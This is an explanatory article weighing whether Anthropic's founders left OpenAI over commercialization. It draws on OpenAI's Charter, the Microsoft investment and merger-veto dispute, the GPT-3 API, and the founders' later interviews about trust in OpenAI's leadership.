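# Did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI because they objected to commercialization?

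## From nonprofit laboratory to paid product: OpenAI from 2018 to the departures

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, in January 2021. OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, had started as a nonprofit. In the two years before the seven left, it set up a company that could take investors' money, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and launched its first commercial product. That order of events suggests an explanation people have repeated ever since, that the founders left in protest at commercialization, meaning turning AI research into products sold for revenue and taking investors' money on the promise of that revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies it. The question has become more pointed since November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares on the stock market.

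### The nonprofit and its Charter

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers and engineers launched OpenAI in December 2015. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2015) promised research to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI reasoned that a laboratory with no financial obligations could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders also left some room for business, since they expected to work with companies to "research and deploy new technologies".

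In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow in building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as new on 10 April. In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for an obligation to act in someone else's interest. It also warned that the work would take "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest that could get in the way of broad benefit.

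One promise in the Charter matters more than the rest for what followed. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is the merge-and-assist clause, and it is an odd thing for an investor to read. Anyone who buys a share of OpenAI's future profits is buying into an organization that has promised, under certain conditions, to give up the contest those profits depend on. (OpenAI restated its principles in April 2026, and according to Index.vn the new version leaves the promise out.)

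The Charter does not forbid OpenAI to sell products or raise capital, so an employee could agree with all of it and still want paying customers. A critic who argues that OpenAI's commercial activity violated the Charter has to show that a particular deal created a conflict of interest or prevented OpenAI from honoring the merge-and-assist clause.

### A company with a ceiling on profits

By early 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would not be enough. In March, OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company, but each stake could pay out only up to a limit agreed in advance, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment,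 and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

Other rules protected the mission from the financial interests of people with stakes in the company. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also repeated its merge-and-assist promise in stronger terms, saying it was willing to merge with a like-minded organization even if that left its investors with nothing.

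These protections would last only as long as the board wanted to keep them, because OpenAI reserved the right to change the structure "as the world changes". It has since done so. OpenAI and Microsoft amended their partnership in late 2025 so that OpenAI could become a for-profit business (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

In the March 2019 post, OpenAI also wrote that its day-to-day work would not change because it could do the most good by concentrating on new technologies, "not commercial products". Critics of its later product can most easily hold this sentence against it. OpenAI hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

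### Microsoft's billion

Four months later, on 22 July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. According to the joint press release (Microsoft, 2019), the companies would jointly build supercomputing technology for Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, and OpenAI would move its services onto Azure. Microsoft would also become OpenAI's "preferred partner for commercializing new AI technologies". In a separate post, OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider.

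Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft's stake in the for-profit company was "significant but not majority", and that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet taken it. Fortune pointed out that part of the billion might go back to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing.

Brockman conceded in his post that a product was the obvious way to cover the costs, but wrote that building one "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft lead in bringing them to market. From July 2019, everyone at OpenAI knew that the laboratory meant to earn money from its research before AGI arrived, which in March it had hoped to avoid. Neither company said in its announcement what would happen to Microsoft's rights if OpenAI ever had to honour the merge-and-assist clause, a point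 that Dario Amodei was pressing in private.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the API

The technologies were language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to continue text that a user supplies. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 but initially withheld it. beSpacific's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020), quoting Wired, says OpenAI considered the software too dangerous to release because it could write convincing fake news. Two recent master's graduates then recreated it. OpenAI later released the original, saying that awareness of the risks had grown and that it had seen no evidence of misuse.

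GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Microsoft (2020) called it the largest language model in the world. This time OpenAI did not publish the model. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API, an interface through which customers sent text to the model on OpenAI's computers and received a continuation. To get a particular kind of answer, customers could put a few examples in the request or supply a larger set for further training. The service began as a free two-month trial for selected users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), and the first users included Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet.

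OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering a commercial product. Revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few outsiders could afford to run them. And an API gave OpenAI control over misuse. It could review each application before launch and cut off customers who produced spam or harassment, whereas nobody can recall a model once it is public. That last argument complicates the idea that safety and sales conflicted. A researcher who had worried about misuse of GPT-2 might well have preferred a paid API to an open release.

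Still, the change of course was real, and quick. Fifteen months separate "not commercial products" from what OpenAI itself called its first commercial product.

### What the GPT-3 licence covered

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3". The word "exclusively" caused some confusion, and OpenAI did not use it in its own post. OpenAI (2020) said that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in "their own products and services", and that existing and future API customers would notice no difference. Microsoft confirmed that OpenAI would keep offering GPT-3 and other models through the API. GeekWire explained that only Microsoft received access to GPT-3's code and the advances behind it. Other companies could send text to the model and get text back, but could not look inside it or build on its workings.

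The companies did not disclose the financial terms (InfoQ, 2020). The published facts therefore support a limited complaint that OpenAI, which had once promised to share its patents with the world, had given one very large company privileged access to its best model. They do not show that Microsoft controlled GPT-3 or could keep others from using it.

### The announcement of December 2020

Three months later, on 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were starting a new project, which they had told OpenAI would "probably focus less on product development" and more on research. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished them well and said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship". OpenAI also quoted Amodei's farewell to staff earlier that month, in which he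 thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work together and added, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity".

The remark about product development is the closest thing to evidence of a commercial motive in the public statements of the time, but it is weak evidence. It is OpenAI's paraphrase of what the leavers had said about their plans, qualified by "probably", and a plan to do more research is not a reason for resigning. Amodei's warm words are also weak evidence that all was well, because people leaving a company seldom air their grievances in its press release. In the same post, OpenAI put Mira Murati, who had led the API's launch, in charge of research, product and partnerships. The company was therefore tying its research more closely to its products just as Amodei's group was leaving for a project it expected to focus more on research.

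Amodei stayed for seventeen months after the Microsoft investment and six months after the API opened. That delay is easier to explain if he was gradually losing patience than if he thought selling AI was wrong in itself.

### Who left, and how many

Later reports gave higher numbers than OpenAI's "handful". AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine others had left. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* reported that Dario left with Daniela and "a dozen other OpenAI employees", for a total of fourteen.

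Anthropic has seven founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, refers to Dario and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that the seven hold nearly identical stakes. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes Dario and six colleagues leaving OpenAI together and marking their last day on a video call. A Chinese summary of an investigation in The Atlantic, by 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, adds that Jack Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat of a staff meeting before OpenAI cut off all seven.

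The higher counts most likely include people who left over the next few months, such as Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, who left in January and February 2021 according to their online profiles. Some lists name Ben Mann, who also left, as an eighth founder. The best summary is that seven founders left as part of a wider group of between eleven and fourteen people.

Most of the seven had worked on the models that OpenAI was now selling, or on the research behind them:

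- **Dario Amodei** helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, by OpenAI's own account, and set the direction of research jointly with Sutskever. In 2017 he had written a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale.
- **Daniela Amodei** was vice president of safety and policy. SmarterX, which publishes a podcast on AI in business, also describes her as a co-leader of the GPT project, though only in a secondhand summary.
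- **Tom Brown** was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.
- **Jared Kaplan**, a physicist from Johns Hopkins University, and **Sam McCandlish** worked on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve as its makers add computing power, data and parameters.
- **Chris Olah** studied interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a neural network.
- **Jack Clark** worked on policy. When Clark (2018) gave written testimony to the US House of Representatives, he was OpenAI's strategy and communications director.

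The roles of Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah come from Neuron Makers, a website without much authority, but they fit Anthropic's own 2021 list of earlier research, which includes GPT-3, scaling laws and interpretability. These people had done more than almost anyone to show that building very large models worked, so whatever they objected to, it was not building such models.

### Anthropic's first money

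Anthropic was founded in January 2021. On 28 May it announced a $124 million Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic named no large technology company among the investors.

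The money would pay for computing-intensive research and for prototypes of "reliable and steerable AI systems". Dario Amodei said the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", which matches what OpenAI had reported in December. He also said that Anthropic would eventually deploy its systems. The phrase "in the immediate term" allowed for later products, which Anthropic went on to offer on a very large scale.

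### Four meanings of the objection

"They objected to commercialization" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The broadest objection is to selling AI at all. Someone with this view would have opposed the API regardless of its price, customers or safeguards. It is also the objection that Anthropic's later business would most plainly contradict.

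Someone might object to **dependence on profit-seeking investors**. A laboratory that owes its backers a return may find it harder to delay a release or to stand aside for a safer rival. OpenAI created its capped-profit company to address this worry, but a person could reasonably find that solution too weak. Anthropic's Series A shows that its founders did not refuse all investment, but not whether they thought some investors more dangerous than others.

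A person can accept both customers and investors and still object to the terms or pace of particular deals, thinking that Microsoft got too much or that GPT-3 went on sale too soon. These are ordinary commercial disputes, which a better contract or a slower schedule could in principle have resolved.

One reading is that the founders objected to the people who would make the decisions, and that the deals mattered mainly for what the founders learned from them about Altman and Brockman. They might have accepted the same licence under leaders they trusted, but redrafting it would not have resolved their distrust. This reading is the closest to Dario Amodei's own later explanations.

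## The case that commercial disputes drove the split

The commercial explanation dates back to at least 28 May 2021, the day Anthropic announced its first funding round. That day, the Financial Times ran an article headlined "Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism". It reported that the schism followed "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's 2019 investment, and attributed this to "two people familiar with the split". Matuschak quotes the sentence in *Anthropic AI*, a page of public research notes.

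This evidence is thin because the two people could have been leavers, colleagues who stayed, or investors who had heard one side's story. The sentence also leaves open whether Microsoft's money caused the differences or merely came before them. But the explanation dates from before ChatGPT existed and before the two companies were fighting over customers, so nobody can dismiss it as a product of their later rivalry.

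The evidence for this view grew considerably in 2026, when reporters at several American publications obtained internal emails, private notes and interviews. Their findings support the argument that OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so its executives kept offering outsiders special claims on a technology they had promised to everyone. On this account, Amodei objected, lost the argument he cared about most, and left to build a laboratory that would sell less. This doesn't depend on him having thought that selling AI was wrong. The notes Amodei kept at the time, which The New Yorker reviewed for an investigation published in April 2026, give the argument some support. Looking back on OpenAI's early years, he wrote, "Everything was a rotating set of schemes to raise money".

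### The Countries plan

The first of these schemes to alarm Amodei dates from 2017, when Elon Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI had to replace his donations. That autumn Amodei hired a policy and ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who gave the executives a presentation on how AI laboratories might avoid an arms race by coordinating with one another and eventually with governments. The presentation led Greg Brockman to suggest that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order.

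Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book and published some of his findings in The Atlantic in September 2026, names Ilya Sutskever as a second author of the idea. According to 龙's summary of his article, five people told Roose that the two men proposed auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments. They reasoned that governments would eventually take such an important technology from a private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them first and use the money. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described a harsher version to The New Yorker, in which each country would have to pay because it feared the others would. He said this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

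Amodei replied in a December 2017 email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. In 龙's account, he warned that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human-rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The Journal adds that he saw the idea of selling AGI to Russia and China as close to treason, and that he thought about resigning.

Only the point about legitimacy concerns commerce itself. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a second Chinese summary of Roose's article, explains that once OpenAI traded future access to AGI for money, it could hardly show that it was working for all of humanity. The warnings about an arms race and atrocities concern who would end up with the technology, and would apply equally if OpenAI gave it away.

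OpenAI disputes the whole description. It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, which covers the New Yorker investigation, quotes a similar reply about frameworks to "encourage cooperation between nations". But it also reports The New Yorker's finding, based on documents from the time, that the plan was real and popular with executives.

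Both sides may be describing parts of the same discussion. According to 量子位, the executives first considered a coalition of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, and only later considered having the United States, China and Russia pay to compete for priority use. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also describes a plan for access to AGI. If OpenAI discussed selling access but not the system itself, its denial is literally true, though that distinction would not have answered any of Amodei's objections.

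The reports also differ on how the plan ended. The New Yorker found that OpenAI dropped it within weeks, after several employees had talked about quitting. 龙 writes that executives shelved it once Microsoft came in, which did not happen until July 2019. If that is right, Microsoft's money took the place of the governments' money. It would also help explain why Amodei helped pitch the Microsoft deal to Bill Gates, which is hard to reconcile with the commercial view. He may have been relieved that OpenAI was turning to a software company instead of an auction among nuclear powers.

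Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by The Information, reports that Amodei next drafted a rule for OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2018, which would have required any company or government that wanted access to AGI to respect democratic and human-rights norms. Other managers voted the idea down, saying that OpenAI was in no position to judge. The rule set conditions for buyers, so it assumed that OpenAI would sell access. In 2017 and 2018, then, Amodei was objecting to particular deals and customers, not to selling AI.

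### Microsoft's power to block a merger

Amodei also wanted OpenAI to state publicly what it would and would not do. He has said that he began drafting the Charter in early 2018 and spent weeks persuading Brockman and Sam Altman to accept its most radical promise, the merge-and-assist clause. So when OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft in the spring of 2019, he was defending something he had written. According to The New Yorker, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and the first was to preserve that clause.

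A power to block mergers mattered so much because it could stop OpenAI from keeping its promise. If Google had come close to building AGI safely, OpenAI could have kept that promise most fully by merging with Google, bringing its models and researchers with it. If Microsoft could refuse the merger, the decision would rest with an investor that stood to lose its share of OpenAI's profits to one of its own largest competitors. OpenAI had warned investors that such a merger might leave them with nothing, but the warning would mean little if the biggest of them could block the merger.

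Even under a veto, OpenAI could still have kept part of the promise by stopping its training of rival models and sending advice. But those steps would have demanded little of OpenAI, and a promise to help a competitor matters only if it also covers more demanding kinds of help.

The New Yorker reports that Altman agreed to Amodei's demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that allowed Microsoft to block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and finally made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he does not remember this.

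Roose gives a different account, according to Chinese summaries. 龙 writes that Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had rejected his term. Amodei concluded that Altman had either given way to close the deal or never raised the matter, and had then lied about it. 量子位 writes that Altman promised to deal with the demand, then failed to get it into the contract while letting Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman does not recall the dispute in this account either.

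These cannot all be accurate accounts of one conversation. In one, Altman says that Microsoft insisted on its veto, which concedes that the veto exists, while in The New Yorker's scene he denies it. There may have been two conversations, or people may have misremembered in the seven years before publication. The versions agree that Amodei asked for protection against a veto, did not get it, and believed Altman had misled him, but they draw heavily on Amodei's side of the story. Altman's failure to remember does little to rebut them, but it doesn't confirm them, and nobody has published the contract.

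The Information also reported friction over the Microsoft deal. In Z Finance's translation, a former OpenAI executive says that the safety team delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months in 2019 because it worried that GPT-3, which was still being trained, might already amount to AGI. The delay annoyed colleagues who wanted the new business to move quickly, and the executive compared the team to a priesthood. This account comes from a single unnamed and unsympathetic source, but it fits the announced terms, under which OpenAI would license only "pre-AGI technologies". If GPT-3 might count as AGI, OpenAI had to decide whether Microsoft could license it. The New Yorker describes a dispute in the last weeks of the negotiation but doesn't mention a delay of months, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

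The dispute over the veto best supports the commercial explanation. It fits the worry about dependence on profit-seeking investors almost exactly, since an investor apparently used its money to obtain power over OpenAI's central safety promise. The dispute was also about the terms of one contract and Altman's honesty. But honesty alone would not have solved the problem, since Microsoft might still have insisted on its veto and OpenAI would still have needed the billion dollars.

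量子位 reports that Amodei wrote in a 2019 email to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary, because commercial pressure would probably override it. The email is better evidence than interviews given years later, since he was writing to people he worked with and had no company of his own to promote. But he also considered moving to DeepMind, which Google owned, and that would have offered little reassurance if his main fear was a profit-seeking owner. Jared Kaplan suggested that they start their own company instead.

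Some people at OpenAI later came to share the fear. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling very capable AI, wrote to the board in 2023: "We are prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". OpenAI had publicly promised Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured. Four people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2%, and researchers suspected that better chips were going to work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. This doesn't establish Amodei's motives in 2020, but it does show that his forecast was reasonable.

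### Who got to use GPT-3

The disputes in 2020 were smaller and more about day-to-day business. While OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with selected customers, Amodei asked Altman which customers had been cleared to use it. Altman sent him a list, but Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned.

The two summaries of Roose differ on what Amodei's complaint was. According to 龙, both lists contained approved customers, so Amodei's grievance was that Altman had hidden some of them. 量子位 writes that the shorter list had gone through internal approval and that Amodei suspected managers of bypassing the review to speed up commercialization. If he was right, this seriously weakens OpenAI's argument that a paid API guards against misuse, because sales could go ahead without the review. Neither summary includes a reply from Altman on this point or names a customer who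 should not have been on the list.

In the other incident, Altman met the rapper Kanye West in 2020 and proposed giving him early access to GPT-3. West had recently posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy award, and his behavior was worrying people well beyond OpenAI. Clark objected and stopped the invitation. The incident proves little about commerce, because West would have been a celebrity tester, not an important source of revenue, and the objection succeeded. At most it suggests that Altman wanted to give new people access to the model faster than the policy staff did.

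Both disputes were about how fast to release GPT-3 and who should decide. Amodei accepted that there would be customers, since he had asked for the approved list. When he set out conditions for staying in 2020, he asked that the safety team be able to stop new product launches, a power that would matter only if OpenAI kept launching products.

### Three parts public good, one part market

The Journal article in To Vima describes a long memo from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI, in which he made a more general criticism. He divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and addresses the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal mix would be 75% public good and 25% market.

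This document is important to the commercial explanation because it dates from the weeks of the departure and criticizes OpenAI's whole approach rather than the character of its executives. It also matches what those who left told OpenAI about their plans. According to 龙, Roose's article also describes Amodei as disliking the decision to commercialize OpenAI, because it abandoned the founding promise about financial return. Amodei now denies that this was why he left, but he could have disliked the decision without leaving over it.

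The memo also counts against the simplest version of the story, that the founders objected to commercialization itself. Amodei was describing a company that would be a quarter commercial, and he disagreed with OpenAI about the proportion.

The Journal's description does not make clear what the percentages measure. They could refer to staff time, to spending, or to how often the public interest should win when it conflicts with a sale. On one reading, a company could earn all its revenue from customers and still devote three quarters of its effort to safety and public benefit, so the memo sets no limit on revenue. On a stricter reading, three quarters of the company must run without regard to the market, which would require generous donors or very patient investors. Amodei may have believed every word of the memo, but he was also making a pitch, since he was about to recruit from among his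 colleagues and a contrast between a market company and a public-good company would have helped him do it.

### Fear of catastrophe

The journalist Karen Hao gives a different explanation in the chapter *Gods and Demons* of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), writing that Amodei and the other founders "fundamentally disagreed" with OpenAI's executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilization. At most companies, Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear would have passed for ordinary executive maneuvering. Because Amodei took the risk very seriously, he saw this conduct as immoral and thought it could endanger humanity.

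Hao has no stake in flattering Anthropic, and she regards both camps as quasi-religious movements that want to keep AI under their own control. On her reading, the Microsoft deal triggered the split by revealing how Altman behaved when the stakes were high, but the underlying cause was a belief about the stakes of AGI. This explains better than the commercial view why losing one clause, a merger veto that would apply only in an imagined future, could seem to Amodei like a betrayal of most of the Charter. The veto is boilerplate if AGI is a distant business prospect, but it could decide who is in charge at a critical moment if AGI may arrive within years and kill people.

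But fear and commerce are hard to separate here. In her own chapter, Hao describes Amodei's position as speeding up AI development while holding back its adoption. Someone who believes that has a safety reason to object to selling AI widely and quickly, so "he left over safety" and "he left over commercialization" can describe the same objection. Hao also reports that many people in the safety camp felt OpenAI was using their work for purposes opposite to their own, because projects that began as safety research, including scaling laws and the use of human feedback in training, later brought it commercial success.

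The merger veto is the only one of these disputes in which the investment itself did the damage. A more trustworthy chief executive could have avoided it only by winning a better contract or turning down the money. More candid managers, by contrast, might have quickly settled the dispute over the customer lists. Amodei's distrust also predated Microsoft's investment. The Countries plan had made him think about resigning in 2017, before OpenAI had a corporate investor or a product.

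Turning down the money would have set Amodei back too. He and his team had argued inside OpenAI for ever larger models, which would cost billions of dollars. That research program, which he wanted to protect from commercial pressure, was a large part of why OpenAI needed commercial money.

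## The case that trust and control mattered more than commerce

Dario Amodei has rejected the commercial explanation. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that there was "a bunch of misinformation" about why his group had left OpenAI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he answers the claim that they disliked the Microsoft deal with one word, "False". He also denied that they disliked commercialization, pointing out that they had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI went on to sell, and that he had been "involved in commercialization" himself. He said the issue was how to do it. He wanted to bring very powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly, and to make safety more than something a company talks about "because it helps with recruiting".

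The argument is sound as far as it goes, since someone who helped sell GPT-3 probably did not think that selling AI was wrong in itself. But people who accept a business often disagree about its contracts, and right after saying "False", Amodei conceded that there had been a lot of questions about exactly how to do the deal with Microsoft. One of them was Microsoft's power to block a merger. "How do you do it" can also cover what an investor gets for its money, which customers get a model, and how soon. His denial rules out a general objection to commercialization, but not objections to specifics like these.

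By then he also had a motive to play down commerce. Big Technology (2025) puts Amazon's total investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's at $3 billion, and with such backers he could hardly say publicly that he had quit over Microsoft's money. Still, his denial is consistent with what he did before he had any backers, when he asked to see the list of approved GPT-3 customers and proposed conditions for selling access to AGI.

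He says instead that his group could have accepted products and investors under leaders they trusted. By his account, they stopped trusting Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and could not get enough power inside OpenAI to make working under them tolerable.

### What the founders have said since 2022

The founders' earliest full explanation came in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast interview published that March. Daniela Amodei said the seven founders had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed closely about AI research and safety. Dario described the bet as scaling plus safety. He said they had been making it inside a larger organization and came to want one that was wholly devoted to it and "could make all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind". Neither of them criticized anyone at OpenAI, but a wish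 to make all the strategic decisions is a wish for control. The host also mentioned that Anthropic meant to create commercial value "down the road", so even before it had a product, Anthropic was not presenting itself as non-commercial.

A contract may have required the politeness. According to 龙, Kevin Roose reported that when the two sides negotiated the exit, they signed an agreement not to disparage each other in public. The lack of public complaints in 2022 is therefore poor evidence that the founders had none.

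Trust became part of the public account in July 2023, when Dario spoke at a Fortune conference. He said a group within OpenAI had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scaling alone would not give models the right values. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) quotes him as adding, "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," but he did not say whom the group distrusted.

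In 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders had accepted the scaling hypothesis but that his group did not feel they were "taking these things seriously", meaning the difficulty of controlling the models and the consequences of their use by people, companies and states. He declined to give his reasons in detail. He was blunter by that summer, when he told Big Technology that the leaders of a company "have to be trustworthy people", and that anyone who works for a dishonest person with insincere motives is "just contributing to something bad", however much they advance the technology.

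Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's book, says that after leaving OpenAI the siblings had used harsher words in private, describing Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

Other founders have put it differently. Jack Clark told Big Technology that they spent half their time at OpenAI trying to convince other people of their views and the other half working. That complaint is about efficiency as much as honesty, and it would apply even if everyone at OpenAI had argued in good faith. Daniela's version has changed the least. In a talk at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) published in June, she said the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something". She added that they had expected Anthropic to be "a commercial entity" and made it a public benefit corporation because they wanted to do business the right way.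 A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose.

### Did Amodei deny that safety was the reason?

Amodei gave his most direct answer in a June 2026 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. Bloomberg released the interview as a film on 10 June, then as an extended version and a three-minute clip on 17 June. The clip's title, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*, could lead viewers to conclude that safety was a cover story.

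Amodei says that there are many valid disagreements to have about safety, and that his group had some of them with OpenAI, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". These remarks appear in the automated transcripts of the film, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), the extended version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and the clip, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). The clip therefore does not show him denying that safety mattered. Business Today erred in the other direction. It reported the same interview as an account of how worries about safety and governance led him to leave, and omitted his statement that disagreements about safety would not have been enough.

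He told Chang that it was impossible to stay because he felt that he could not trust people, that "their values are not what they say they are", and that they were not in it for the reasons they gave. In the extended version and the clip, he also speaks of "disturbing patterns of behavior" and points out that people at Anthropic disagree with him too, but stay. An employee who loses an argument about safety can accept the result if he thinks his boss weighed it honestly, but if he thinks the boss was pretending, he has no reason to expect a better result next time or to rely on any promise that came out of the argument.

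Trust and safety were overlapping motives, because much of what Amodei doubted was whether OpenAI's leaders meant what they said about safety. He also linked honesty to business. In the extended interview, he said he had learned from working at other companies, and from watching them, that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will either betray those values or become irrelevant. He had given colleagues a similar warning about commercial pressure in 2019.

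Across the interviews, the founders never name commercialization as the reason they left, and they always describe a small group with a shared plan. In 2022 they described OpenAI merely as a larger organization with other things to do, but by 2026 they were calling its leaders dishonest. Although the accusations grew along with the rivalry, Amodei did not invent them for commercial advantage, because the notes he kept at OpenAI already describe Altman misleading him.

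### Quarrels over power and credit

The interviews describe few specific incidents. A Wall Street Journal reconstruction by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, published in March 2026 and republished by To Vima, describes many. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They accept that safety concerns drove the departure, but they also attribute it to old personal grievances and disputes over power and credit.

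The first damage to trust came in 2017, when one of OpenAI's early projects was failing. Elon Musk, then the main donor, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to list every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei watched colleagues go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had made the two men a promise as well, that they could dismiss him if they came to think he was performing badly. The promises do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can have the power to dismiss a chief executive without running the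 company. But Amodei had accepted Altman as protection against Brockman and Sutskever, who might be able to remove Altman whenever they chose.

OpenAI's leaders fought over who would work on the language models. Alec Radford, a researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela Amodei, who was leading the project with Radford, told Brockman no, and when Altman asked whether there was any way to make it work, she offered to step down rather than accept him. At a staff meeting, Dario listed the reasons for keeping Brockman out, one of which was that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences had become part of a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman gave way.

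Amodei also felt slighted. He told people that Altman underplayed his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast despite having contributed less to it than he had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei grew angry when he learned the slide was for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about. In November 2019 Altman tried to settle matters by making Amodei vice president of research, reporting directly to him, and telling the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, according to Altman's email, Amodei agreed not to denigrate projects that others wanted to bet on.

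The peace lasted a few months, until Altman summoned the siblings and accused them of plotting against him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela brought in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began to shout. The New Yorker describes much the same scene, drawing partly on Amodei's notes, but in its account Altman accuses them of planning a coup. Altman told the magazine that this was not quite his recollection and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

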